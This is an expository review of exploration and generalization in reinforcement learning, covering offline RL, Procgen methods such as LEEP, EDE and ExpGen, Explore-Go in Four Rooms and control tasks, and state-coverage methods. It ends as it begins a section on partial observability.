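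An agent trained on incomplete data must also decide whether to try actions that the data do not cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two slot machines. The data showed that one machine paid out half the time and contained nothing about the other. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chose the familiar machine. An agent trained to maximize its average return over the plausible environments tried the unfamiliar machine first and then settled on the better one. This second agent lost a little when the unfamiliar machine was worse and gained much more when that machine was better.

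In larger tasks, removing the penalty makes the agent overestimate the values of untried actions again. Ni, Derman and colleagues reduced this overestimation by having the agent plan with learned models of the environment, often for 64 to 512 steps ahead. Across 33 datasets, their method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it beat the best previous results on seven. In realistic tasks, it did best where the data came from poor policies, or from moderately good policies with moderate coverage.

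*Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. Its training method, which teaches a model to switch strategies based on the results so far, outperformed standard reinforcement learning on mathematical problems.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (September 2026) argued in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that agents should learn to adapt whenever they will keep gaining experience after training. They accept that some caution may still be necessary, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish incomplete data about an unchanged environment from a change in the environment itself, and argue that adapting can help with both. Calculating the posterior exactly remains impractical in most tasks, and how to choose the prior is still an open problem. They suggest basing the prior on a foundation model, a large network trained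 on broad data about how environments behave.

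## Procgen: training on 200 levels and playing new ones

Ghosh and colleagues used their theory to build an algorithm, LEEP, and tested it on Procgen, a popular benchmark of 16 simple video games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen to measure how well agents play new levels. A program generates each level from a number, which determines the layout, the background, and where and when objects appear. In Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. In Heist, a thief collects coloured keys to open the locks around a gem. In BigFish, a fish eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. The agent sees a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions.

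In the usual test, the agent trains on 200 easy levels of one game for 25 million steps and then plays levels from the game's full range. A harder version has 500 training levels and 200 million steps. Nearly every test level is new because the supply of levels is almost endless. *Explore-Go* treats all test levels as unreachable during training, so exploring the training levels can help only indirectly.

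### How the gap shrinks as levels are added

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each. Agents trained on small sets overfitted strongly in almost every game, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between scores on training levels and scores on new ones.

In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the training score, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difference to an implicit curriculum, in which what an agent learns in some levels helps it in others. They also chose one difficult level in each of eight games, including Maze and Heist. A PPO agent trained only on that level earned no reward in 200 million steps, because random exploration almost never reached one. Adding levels can therefore help with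 insufficient exploration as well as overfitting.

In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order, and agents had to complete each one to reach the next, roughly as in an Atari game. The agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the 20th. Almost nothing they had learned carried over when the levels then came in random order.

### LEEP: policies trained on different samples of levels

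Ghosh and colleagues' theory calls for an agent that acts randomly where it is uncertain and decisively elsewhere. LEEP approximates this with four policies:

1. For each policy, draw a random sample of the training levels, with replacement. If a sample has 200 draws, it contains about 127 different levels.
2. Train each policy πᵢ with PPO on its own sample.
3. Combine the four into one policy, π(a|s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a|s) / Σ maxᵢ πᵢ(a′|s), where the sum runs over all actions a′.
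4. During training, penalize each policy for departing from the combined one.

Suppose three policies are certain that the mouse should go left at a junction and the fourth is certain that it should go right. Averaging them would give left a probability of 75%. LEEP takes the highest probability that any policy assigns to each action and then rescales, so it gives each direction 50%. If all four policies agree, the combined policy does the same as they do.

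In tests on four games, LEEP beat PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. The difference was starkest with only 50 training levels of Maze. PPO's score in new mazes fell as training went on and ended below the score of the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline. Averaging the four policies worked less well than taking their maximum. An ensemble without the penalty also did worse than LEEP, but it still beat PPO. The benefit therefore came partly from having several policies and partly from how LEEP linked them.

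### EDE: exploring where value estimates disagree

EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble) adapts the UCB rule that Jiang and colleagues used on the five-by-five grid, replacing the visit counts with an estimate of uncertainty.

A DQN estimates only the average return of each action. EDE builds on QR-DQN, which predicts the whole distribution of possible returns as a list of 200 quantiles. EDE makes five such predictions, with five output networks, or heads, that share one image-processing network. For a given state and action, let θᵢⱼ be quantile j according to head i, let θ̄ⱼ be the average of that quantile over the heads, and let Q be the average of everything. Then

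epistemic variance = average over i and j of (θᵢⱼ − θ̄ⱼ)²

irreducible variance = average over j of (θ̄ⱼ − Q)².

The epistemic variance measures how much the heads' predictions differ for the same quantile. The irreducible variance measures how spread out the returns are when the heads' predictions are averaged. Suppose there are two heads with two quantiles each. If both heads predict returns of 0 and 10, the epistemic variance is 0 and the irreducible variance is 25. If one head predicts 4 and 4 and the other predicts 6 and 6, the epistemic variance is 1 and the irreducible variance is 0.

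The distinction matters in Procgen because the same situation can have different values in different levels, and the agent does not know which level it is in. An agent that cannot tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart would keep seeking out such situations, just as it would keep seeking out a dice roll.

EDE collects data with 64 copies of the agent, called workers, which play in parallel. Worker k takes the action with the highest value of

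Q(s, a) + φₖ σ(s, a),

where σ is the square root of the epistemic variance. The coefficient φₖ falls from about 18 for the most exploratory worker to 0.5 for the least. Jiang and colleagues gave the workers different coefficients because a network may forget parts of the game that it rarely sees, even with a UCB bonus, once the agent plays the training levels well. The most exploratory workers keep supplying such data, which PPO lacked in the T-maze once its route had settled.

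The heads also need to stay different enough for their disagreement to be informative. Each head starts from its own random weights and learns from its own batches of data, and only one randomly chosen head at a time updates the shared network. With five heads, training takes about two and a half times as long as for QR-DQN.

Across the 16 games, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN. Both of its additions contributed, since EDE did better than QR-DQN with either one alone. QR-DQN with only the epistemic bonus did better than both plain QR-DQN and QR-DQN with only varied workers. Two methods that explore according to total uncertainty did worse than an ordinary DQN, although they compete well on Atari games. Repeating a random action for several steps, which takes an agent further from its usual route, helped only slightly. Exploring where the agent still had something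 to learn therefore mattered more than straying far from its usual route.

Jiang and colleagues use a simplified BigFish to explain why this can help in new levels. In training, a small fish is always above the agent, so the agent learns to swim up. Another small fish is to the right, but reaching it takes longer. In a new level, a large fish is above the agent. An agent that has only swum up cannot distinguish "swim up" from "avoid the large fish", because both rules produced the same behaviour in training. An agent that has also tried the longer route, and run into large fish from several directions, has data that distinguish the two rules.

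Jiang and colleagues also tested EDE on Crafter, an open-world survival game that generates a new world for every episode. The number of training worlds is practically infinite, so Crafter tests how efficiently an agent learns across many environments rather than how well it copes with too few. They took an existing implementation of Rainbow, an improved DQN, and changed only its exploration. This raised its score after a million steps from 4.3% to 11.7%. By comparison, PPO scored 4.6%, DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game, scored 10.0%, and a specialized network with about a hundred times as many parameters scored 12.1%. Better exploration helped a great deal even when training environments were plentiful.

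### ExpGen: exploring during the test

ExpGen explores at a different time. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, found that a policy trained only to explore carries over to new levels much better than one trained to earn the game's reward. They trained the exploring policy with this reward:

r(sₜ) = log ‖sₜ − s′‖,

where sₜ is a shrunken version of the current image and s′ is the second most similar image from earlier in the same episode. The agent does well if it keeps producing images unlike those it has already seen. It has a memory, which helps it avoid places it has been, and in Maze it learns to stay away from the cheese, because finding the cheese ends the episode.

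After training on 200 mazes, the exploring policy scored only 1.7% lower in new mazes, while a policy trained to find the cheese scored 38.8% lower. In Jumper, a game about a rabbit looking for a carrot, the score dropped 8.5% for the exploring policy and 27.5% for the one trained to find the carrot. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploration is harder to memorize because it depends on the layout of a level and not on where the reward is. They leave a proof to future work.

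An agent that avoids the cheese does not win games, so ExpGen also trains ten policies on the ordinary reward. In a new level, it works as follows:

1. Each of the ten policies chooses an action.
2. If enough of them choose the same one, the agent takes it. Maze requires six and Heist eight.
3. Otherwise the exploring policy takes over for a random number of steps, usually only a few, and then the ten policies choose again.

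The random number prevents a loop in which the exploring policy moves the agent one square and the ten policies immediately move it back.

ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP, the best earlier method, and 56% for PPO. In Heist it solved 74%, compared with 45% for LEEP and 24% for PPO. ExpGen's success rate in Maze fell to 62% when random actions replaced its exploring policy. Most of the improvement over PPO therefore came from exploring well rather than from detecting disagreement.

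Part of ExpGen's success in Maze may come from searching the maze more than from working out the route. The exploring policy covered every reachable square in about 70% of mazes, so it often passes close to the cheese, and the ten policies then need to agree only on the last few moves. A roundabout route still gets the full score because Maze and Heist give a reward of 10 for completing a level and deduct nothing for extra steps.

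### The three methods on the same games

The table gives average scores in new levels after 25 million training steps on 200 levels. EDE's scores come from Jiang and colleagues. The others come from Zisselman and colleagues, who also ran LEEP on the games that Ghosh and colleagues had left out. IDAAC, a 2021 method by Raileanu and Fergus, changes how the agent learns its representation. Each game's range runs from the score of an agent that cannot see the screen to roughly the best possible score. The last row gives the average over all 16 games after each game's score is rescaled to its range.

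| Game | Range | PPO | LEEP | EDE | ExpGen | IDAAC | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 to 10 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 3.5 to 10 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Miner | 1.5 to 13 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| BigFish | 1 to 40 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 22.1 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| StarPilot | 2.5 to 64 | 24.9 | 3.2 | 49.6 | 31.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
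| Dodgeball | 1.5 to 19 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 13.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Plunder | 4.5 to 30 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| All 16, rescaled | 0 to 1 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

No method is best in every game. LEEP's overall average is below PPO's, mainly because in games such as Miner and StarPilot it also did badly on its training levels. EDE has the highest scores in BigFish, StarPilot and Dodgeball. It scored 13.3 in Dodgeball, although Zisselman and colleagues wrote in 2023, the year EDE was published, that every method they knew of did badly in that game.

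Jiang and colleagues reported that EDE beat IDAAC on the median and roughly matched it on the mean. But on the scale in the table, the scores they list for individual games give a median of 0.39 for EDE and 0.53 for IDAAC. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since they tuned EDE on BigFish alone, while the IDAAC scores come from settings chosen for each game.

EDE's scores in Maze, Heist and Miner are below those of an agent that cannot see the screen. Keshari's *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) may help explain how this can happen. PPO normally draws its actions at random from the probabilities it has learned, in both training and testing. Keshari had PPO agents trained for 8 million steps always choose the most probable action instead. In new levels of Miner, their average score fell from 5.93 to 0.60, while an agent that moved at random scored 1.17. In Heist,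 their average fell from 2.88 to 0.45, compared with 3.15 for random moves.

A likely reason is that an agent without randomness repeats a failing sequence of moves, as the DQN did when it guessed image labels, though Keshari did not isolate this effect. EDE takes its highest-valued action 95% of the time in tests. In Heist it scored 7.2 on its training levels and 1.5 on new ones, so it may often have got stuck. In Miner it scored only 1.1 even in training, so it had not learned that game. PPO's random choices let it explore crudely during the test, which makes it a stronger baseline in these games than it would be without them.

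### Gaining knowledge and recovering from mistakes

EDE and ExpGen both use disagreement within an ensemble, but at different times. EDE uses it during training to explore situations that the agent would otherwise neglect, and the agent has to learn from them before the test begins. ExpGen uses it during the test to detect when the agent doesn't know enough, and then moves the agent to a place where it may know what to do.

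Zisselman and colleagues compared the two uses directly in Maze. They trained a single PPO agent on a weighted sum of the game's reward and the exploration reward. With the best weights, it did better in new mazes than plain PPO but worse than ExpGen. Knowing the 200 training mazes more thoroughly helps only a little in a maze with different walls, whereas the ability to search applies to any maze.

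Knowledge is more useful in BigFish and Dodgeball. Large fish are dangerous in every BigFish level, so an agent that has met them from many directions can use that experience in any level. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, EDE kept 84% of its Dodgeball training score in new levels, while PPO kept about 30%. EDE also scored three times as high as PPO in training, so part of its advantage is that it learned the game better. The ability to recover from mistakes helps less in these games because touching a larger fish in BigFish or a wall in Dodgeball ends the episode, whereas a wrong turn in Maze only wastes time.

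Exploring during the test is also risky outside games. Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge that one wrong action can lead to disaster in some settings, and propose another ensemble to rule out actions that look unsafe. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) had already found that agents could perform perfectly in the training environments and still cause catastrophes in new ones, such as running into a deadly obstacle. In a simple grid world, averaging an ensemble and adding a classifier that blocked dangerous actions greatly reduced the number of catastrophes. In CoinRun, similar methods did not reduce the number significantly, but the ensemble's uncertainty helped to predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead, early enough to call for human help.

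### The case for better representations

Most research has treated this as a problem of representation. On this view, a network trained on 200 levels learns features that identify particular levels, such as a background, and the remedy is to make it ignore them. Data augmentation and regularization are both meant to do this. Data augmentation recolours, crops or otherwise alters the training images, while regularization restricts the network, for example by switching off random parts of it during training.

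Training a network to predict values encourages it to recognize individual levels. Two levels may look alike now but offer different rewards later, so the network can predict both values accurately only by using some detail that distinguishes them. That detail may be irrelevant to choosing the right action. IDAAC therefore uses separate networks to learn values and actions, and also trains the policy's features to carry no information about the order of the observations in an episode.

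The results support this view in many games. IDAAC scored 18.5 to PPO's 2.9 in BigFish, and 23.3 to PPO's 7.8 in Plunder. It explores much as PPO does, yet its average over all 16 games is higher than those of LEEP, EDE and the version of ExpGen that doesn't use IDAAC. Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks did better on both the training levels and new ones, while a small network of a kind often used for Atari games hardly learned at all.

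Augmentation can also make up for missing environments when the designer knows how environments differ. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, trained agents on control tasks with a single setting of quantities such as friction or mass. They used the equations of motion to calculate how each recorded step would have changed under slightly different settings, and trained on the calculated steps too. They proved that the resulting error in the Q-values grows at most with the square of the distance from the original setting. The method depends on environments changing smoothly between settings, which a maze does not do when a wall moves.

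Jiang and colleagues, who advocate exploration, reply that a tabular agent failed in their grid experiment even though it had no learned representation that could be wrong. They also greatly improved Rainbow in Crafter without changing how it processed images.

Zisselman and colleagues built a version of Maze that hides the walls and the cheese, so the agent sees only its own position. The agent has a memory, so it can discover walls by bumping into them. After training on 128 mazes, it solved 85% of them but did no better than a random policy in new ones. It had learned to work out from its own movements which training maze it was in, and then to follow the memorized route. Removing distracting details from what the agent sees could not prevent this, because there were almost none.

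Ignoring irrelevant details was not enough in every game, but the experiment does not show that representation is unimportant. An agent that can see the walls could in principle learn to solve any maze, and with enough training levels it does. The best results came from adding ExpGen to IDAAC, which raised the average over the 16 games from 0.50 to 0.58. About four fifths of this gain from exploring during the test came from Maze and Heist, the two games where IDAAC had improved little or not at all on PPO.

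Adding more exploration to PPO during training has had less consistent results. *Explore-Go* begins each training episode with up to 200 steps by a separate exploring agent, so the main agent starts from more varied places. On Procgen, it may have improved scores in new levels of BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, but the differences were uncertain. The researchers suspect that the exploring agent explored poorly.

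### Results from 2025 and 2026

It is unclear whether exploration methods still get the best results on Procgen. Researchers continue to use the benchmark to test other kinds of improvement. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the 200-level test on networks that represent states in curved space, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses it on a more stable form of Q-learning. Keshari also cites VSOP-3D, a 2024 method by Jesson and Jiang that improved Procgen results with a larger network and a change to the learning algorithm, not a new way of exploring.

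The newest scores are hard to compare with those from 2023 because test procedures differ. Keshari examined the code of 12 earlier Procgen projects and found that six report a running average of test scores collected while the agent is still learning, so the scores they report are not those of any one finished agent. Keshari also compared two network designs in Heist and found that the difference in their scores on new levels was statistically significant with some random selections of test levels but not with others.

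The games in which ExpGen made the most progress remain hard for standard methods. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes Maze and Heist as the most challenging Procgen games for generalization. In its experiments, agents learned both games from human demonstrations, and they did better in new levels if the demonstrators could not see everything and had to explore. In Keshari's tests from September 2026, PPO agents trained on Heist for 25 million steps solved 69% of their training levels, compared with 35% for random moves. They solved 30% of new levels, which was indistinguishable from the 32% for random moves.

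## Four Rooms: wider coverage and accurate values

On Procgen, exploring the training levels more thoroughly sometimes improved scores on new levels, although the agent could not have reached the new levels from the old ones. This is puzzling because an agent that knows the shortest route to the goal doesn't need the rest of the level for the training task, and learning about it may waste some of the network's capacity. In Amidar, varied starts probably helped because they separated features that otherwise always occurred together. Weltevrede and colleagues (2026) develop a similar explanation and test it in Four Rooms, a grid world small enough to calculate the correct value of every state.

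### Four colours on a cross

Their explanation starts with an even smaller example. The agent moves on a cross whose four arms are each two squares long. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the centre, which ends the episode. It can also step directly from the tip of one arm to the tip of the next. In each of the four training contexts, the agent starts at the tip of a different arm, and the background has a different colour: blue, green, red or magenta. The test uses the same starting squares on a white background. No action changes the background, so every test state is unreachable.

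The best route always leads straight to the centre, so an agent that keeps to the best routes sees only eight states, two for each colour. If the blue context starts at the top, "down" is the right action in both blue states, and the agent can choose correctly from the colour alone. But the agent can also walk into the other arms, which brings the number of reachable states to 32, eight squares in each of four colours. Across all 32, each colour occurs equally often with each correct action, so a rule based on colour would be right only a quarter of the time. An agent that has learned the correct action in all 32 must use its position, which works just as well on white.

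On the best routes, this is the same effect as policy confounding in the T-maze, but here the agent could never have visited the test states. Weltevrede and colleagues trained PPO agents on the cross for 50,000 steps, in 100 runs. The agents learned the training contexts almost perfectly but did not reliably reach the centre on white. Other PPO agents began each training episode with up to eight random moves. They learned more slowly, but ended with similar training performance and did much better on white.

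The extra states therefore act as data augmentation. A designer who knew that colour was irrelevant could recolour the training images, but an exploring agent gets the same images by walking to another arm, without anyone knowing in advance what is irrelevant. However, exploration can only recombine what the training contexts contain, so an agent trained on a single blue context would never see another colour. Even a network that learns to ignore four colours may still respond to a fifth.

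Jiang and colleagues had instead argued that the benefit arises because a network may represent an unreachable state much like a reachable one, so that what it learns about the reachable state carries over to the unreachable one. The two explanations are compatible, because training on varied states encourages the network to represent such states similarly.

### Why exploratory data have poor targets

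When Weltevrede and colleagues added a small share of random exploratory steps to a DQN's replay buffer in Four Rooms, its value estimates became less accurate on average over the states of the training contexts. Its training performance hardly changed, and its test performance improved slightly.

A two-step example shows where such errors come from. Suppose an exploring agent moves from state A to state B and then turns right, although the best action in B is to turn left. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 that is 20 actions away, turning left has a value of 0.83. The agent has never moved forward in B, and its network's estimate for that action happens to be 0.95. Q-learning bases the target for the first step on the highest estimate in B, so the target is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94 instead of the correct 0.99 × 0.83 = 0.82. The second step doesn't correct the overestimate, because the agent turned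 right and learned nothing about moving forward.

An agent following its own policy would have moved forward in B, because that action had the highest estimated value, and would have found that the estimate was too high. An exploring agent chooses actions for other reasons, so it often leaves such errors uncorrected. Even if it tries all three actions in B, their targets depend on the estimated values at the next step, which may be wrong for the same reason.

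Wrong targets can undo some of the benefit of augmentation. If the target for one square of the cross is wrong on red and right on the other colours, the network can fit all four targets only by using colour again. The extra data may still help overall, because colour predicts the right action less well than it did on the best routes. Weltevrede and colleagues expect the net effect to depend on the environment.

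### Explore-Go

Their remedy is Explore-Go, the method from the Procgen tests. Each training episode begins with an exploring phase of random length, between 0 and K steps, run by a policy that does not use the task's reward. Then the ordinary policy takes over and treats the current state as the start of the episode. The agent learns only from the steps after the takeover. There is no exploring phase during testing.

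This resembles the exploring starts that helped in Amidar. From each new starting state, the agent acts on its highest estimates and so finds out whether they are right. As its policy improves, its values should become accurate along the whole route from there to the goal. All the training steps also come from the agent's own policy, so Explore-Go, unlike EDE, works with PPO, which needs such data.

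Explore-Go discards all the experience from its exploring phase, which can be much of an episode. In Four Rooms K was 50, so the phase could last up to 50 steps and would average 25 if nothing cut it short. If the agent then needs 20 steps to reach the goal, Explore-Go discards more than half of an average episode. Weltevrede and colleagues count the discarded steps in their comparisons, so Explore-Go has to do better with less training data.

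### Results in Four Rooms

Four Rooms is a grid of four rooms connected by narrow doorways. The agent sees an image of the whole grid and can turn left, turn right or move forward. It gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal within 100 steps and 0 otherwise, so its average return is its success rate. Contexts differ in the agent's starting position and direction, and in the positions of the goal and doorways. The agent cannot move the goal or the doorways, so a test context is reachable only if some training context has the same goal and doorway positions.

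Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 contexts for 8 million steps and tested them on 200 unreachable ones, with 20 random seeds for each method. All the agents explored with a novelty bonus based on counts:

η(s, a) = 1/√N(s, a) if the agent takes action a in state s for the first time in the current episode, and 0 otherwise.

Here N(s, a) counts the tries since training began. The DQN learned two estimates for each action, Q for the task's reward and U for future novelty, and chose the action with the highest Q + βU. During the exploring phase of Explore-Go, it chose actions by U alone. The bonus could not directly distort the reward estimates because it never entered Q.

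Explore-Go improved test performance with both DQN and PPO, although it somewhat lowered PPO's training performance. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) report that PPO with Explore-Go scored 0.92 in the training contexts and 0.74 in new ones after the same amount of training. Even with varied starting states, the agent failed in about a quarter of the new contexts. The method was not very sensitive to K, but it did worse when K was too small to produce varied starts or so large that little of each episode was left for training.

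To test whether more exploration alone would have done as well, Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with two other ways of making a DQN explore more. One raised β from 0.01 to 0.5. The other used 50 parallel workers, as in EDE, with β varying across them from about 0.45 down to 0.03. They then measured how many of the reachable state-action pairs each agent had tried, how many reachable states its replay buffer contained, and the average error of its values over all reachable states.

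Wide coverage was not enough to match Explore-Go in new contexts. The agent with varied workers tried more state-action pairs than Explore-Go but did worse in those contexts. Its values were also less accurate, and their error fell only slowly to about the level of the ordinary DQN's. The agent with a higher β explored more than the ordinary DQN and had a more varied buffer, but its values were no more accurate than the DQN's, and it also did worse than Explore-Go in new contexts.

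This comparison left out the ensemble that directs EDE's exploration, so it does not show that EDE as a whole is worse. It also does not prove that inaccurate values caused the difference, because Explore-Go changes where episodes start and what the buffer contains, as well as how accurate the values are. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and value error.

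A further experiment comes closer. It kept Explore-Go as it was but also added the steps from the exploring phase to the replay buffer. The agent's values became less accurate, and it performed worse in new contexts. Episodes still began with the same kind of exploring phase, so the new starting states cannot explain the change. But the buffer holds only 500,000 steps, so the exploratory steps also displaced some of the agent's own.

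### The same states with right and wrong labels

The 2025 study separates coverage from accuracy more cleanly, though for actions rather than values. It uses policy distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to imitate a trained agent, the teacher. The teacher was a PPO agent trained with Explore-Go in Four Rooms. Weltevrede and colleagues collected one set of states from the teacher's routes, and another set with half of its data from those routes and half from a policy that only explored.

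When the student learned what the teacher would do in each state, it did better in new contexts with the mixed set than with the teacher's routes alone. When it instead copied the actions recorded in the data, the mixed set made it do considerably worse, because half of those actions came from a policy that never earned a reward. The exploratory states therefore helped only when they were paired with good actions. That policy's actions were much worse training targets than slightly inaccurate values would be, so the experiment does not show how much harm the errors in a DQN's targets do.

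The best results came from averaging the policies of ten students trained on the teacher's routes from many explored starting states. Together, the students did significantly better in new contexts than the teacher. Collecting the data took only about 12% more steps than the teacher's own training.

A second task in the same study suggests how much coverage can help without new environments. A robot arm has to move its hand to a target, and contexts differ in the arm's shoulder position and starting pose. The arm cannot move its shoulder, so it cannot reach new shoulder positions. A student trained on the teacher's routes in four contexts scored 1.20 in those and 0.39 in new ones. Adding routes from random starting poses in the same four contexts raised the score in new contexts to 0.49, which closed about an eighth of the gap.

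Training on more contexts had a much larger effect. In a simpler version of the task, where only the shoulder's position varied, students trained on two, four and eight contexts scored 0.39, 0.78 and 1.11 in new contexts. Their training scores were about 1.17 in each case.

### Control tasks

Weltevrede and colleagues also tested Explore-Go on Reacher and Finger Turn, two simulated robot tasks from the standard DeepMind Control Suite. In both, the agent has to bring part of a mechanism to a target whose position it cannot change. Each episode lasted 500 steps, and the exploring phase consisted of up to 200 random actions.

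The benefit depended on what the agent observed. In one version, a SAC agent received a short list of numbers describing the robot's state and trained on five contexts. Explore-Go gave it at most a slight advantage in both tasks, and Weltevrede and colleagues call the significance questionable. In the other, the agent received images and trained on 30 contexts. The baseline was RAD, which is SAC with randomly cropped training images. Explore-Go clearly improved RAD's test performance in Finger Turn but not in Reacher.

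Varied starting states improved results in Finger Turn even with ordinary data augmentation already in use, so they can add something that cropping does not. Images contain more features that might mislead an agent than a short list of numbers does, which could explain why the benefit was clearest with images. However, the image and numeric versions also differed in their algorithms and numbers of contexts.

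Most of Explore-Go's successes, including one in a first-person maze with hidden information, come from tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge this and leave other kinds of task to future work. They also chose environments that are easy to explore, and did not study in detail which exploration policy produces the best starting states.

That choice may account for the uncertain results on Procgen. In the three games where *Explore-Go* reports a possible benefit, other objects move by themselves, so the situation changes even if an agent that explores poorly hardly moves. The method made no significant difference in 11 of the other games and may have made PPO slightly worse in Chaser and Ninja.

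### When coverage shrinks again

An agent that seeks novelty can explore widely at first and still end up with narrow coverage. In *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026) mapped where agents went in a grid of nine rooms over 600,000 steps. An agent with a count-based novelty bonus explored aggressively early on, but its visits soon concentrated on the shortest path between the start and the goal. This is probably because a novelty bonus shrinks with every visit, while the reward at the goal stays the same. The agent's new data then come almost entirely from one route, as they did in the T-maze.

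Their own method, SIERL, keeps sending the agent to the edge of the region it knows. At the start of each episode, it picks a moderately familiar subgoal. The agent heads for the subgoal and then for the main goal. SIERL measures the familiarity of a route by multiplying N/(N + 1) over all its states, where N is the number of visits to each state in the replay buffer. In the four-room version of the task, it excludes subgoals whose routes have a familiarity above 0.8. A route of ten states exceeds 0.8 once the agent has visited each state 45 times, and a longer route needs more visits per state.

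SIERL's coverage kept spreading after the agent had found the goal. When Sotirchos and colleagues asked agents to reach randomly chosen squares in the four-room grid, SIERL beat every other method, although the agent with the novelty bonus was better at reaching the main goal. Wider coverage may not be the only reason SIERL did better on random squares, because SIERL also trains the agent to pursue many different goals. All the squares were in the training grid, so the test measured performance in reachable states, not in new layouts.

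Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, distinguish between the states an agent discovers during training and the states its final policy still visits. Their method, ROVER, aims for a final policy that spreads its time evenly. If d(s) is the share of time that the policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted, ROVER tries to minimize

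Σ d(s)².

With four states, this sum is 0.25 if the agent divides its time equally, 0.33 if it spends half its time in one state and divides the rest equally, and 1 if it never leaves one state. When the agent's observations are images, ROVER also counts pairs of states that its network represents as similar. It then spreads the agent's time over states that the network represents differently, which may not correspond to different places.

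Pratticò and colleagues divided a U-shaped maze into cells to check the results against the agent's true position. They trained each method for 250,000 steps without reward, then counted the cells its final policy visited in 50 attempts. The table shows the average percentage of cells visited over nine training runs, with separate results for agents that saw images and agents that received their exact position and speed.

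| Method | What the agent seeks | Images | Position and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | Nothing | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| MAXENT | Evenly spread visits | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| CIC | Skills with distinguishable results | 20.5 | 82.0 |
| RND | States that a network predicts badly | 23.6 | 47.7 |
| SMM | States it has visited too rarely | 25.2 | 60.1 |
| ICM-APT | States unlike those seen before | 65.0 | 65.3 |
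| ROVER | Evenly divided time | 81.3 | 83.2 |

When the agents saw images, five of the six trained policies covered less of the maze than random moves did. The sixth, ROVER, covered more, but its lead of about five percentage points is smaller than the variation between runs of the random policy. The maze is also small, which favours random moves. CIC's coverage fell the most, from 82.0% with exact positions to 20.5% with images, so good coverage in the first setting does not imply good coverage in the second.

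The agents with low figures may still have seen the rest of the maze during training. In a related grid-world experiment, Pratticò and colleagues found that several methods collected varied data over all of training, but that their policies at any one time often concentrated on a single region. RND, for example, rewards the agent for visiting an unfamiliar region until the network learns to predict it, and then the agent moves on. If the network's predictions for an earlier region later get worse, the agent goes back.

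Explore-Go depends on how its exploring policy behaves, because that determines where the next episodes start. Random moves were enough on the cross and in the control tasks. On Procgen, the exploring agent learned with RND from images, and that combination covered less than a quarter of the U-shaped maze. Low coverage may partly explain why Explore-Go helped so little on Procgen, although nobody has measured its coverage of Procgen levels in this way.

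*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) identifies another reason why coverage can stall. What counts as novel keeps changing, so the network has to keep adapting, and it can gradually lose its ability to learn. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, a growing share of the network's neurons became almost inactive, and the agent eventually stopped reaching new places. Exploration continued when the researchers regularly moved the network's weights part of the way towards new random values.

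Their algorithm, DEVOTE, also addresses inaccurate targets. It uses one policy to explore and another to earn reward. It bases the targets for the task's reward on what the second policy would do next, because the exploring policy would distort them. Unlike Explore-Go, it trains on the exploratory steps, so a target can still depend on an action that the agent has never tried. DEVOTE partly resets only the networks that guide exploration, so the agent's estimates of the task's reward stay intact.

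## Hidden state: partial observability and overfitting

In Four Rooms, the agent sees the whole grid, so each image contains everything it needs to choose a move. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings must also rely on memory, and this makes incomplete exploration worse. It needs experience of observation sequences as well as states, and there are many more sequences than states. Different places may look the same, so the agent may not notice that it is somewhere new. Exploring is also harder when the agent can't see where its last action has taken it.

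### From states to histories

In a POMDP, the history is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. It contains all the information the agent could use, so in principle the agent can treat each history as a state. But a complete history rarely occurs twice, so most agents keep a summary, such as the last few observations and actions.

Remembering even a few past steps greatly increases the number of cases an agent has to learn. Suppose there are five possible observations and two actions. An agent that keeps only the current observation has five cases to learn. If it also keeps the previous observation and action, it has 5 × 2 × 5 = 50. With one more step it has 500, and with ten observations in all it has five billion, even though the environment may have only five states.

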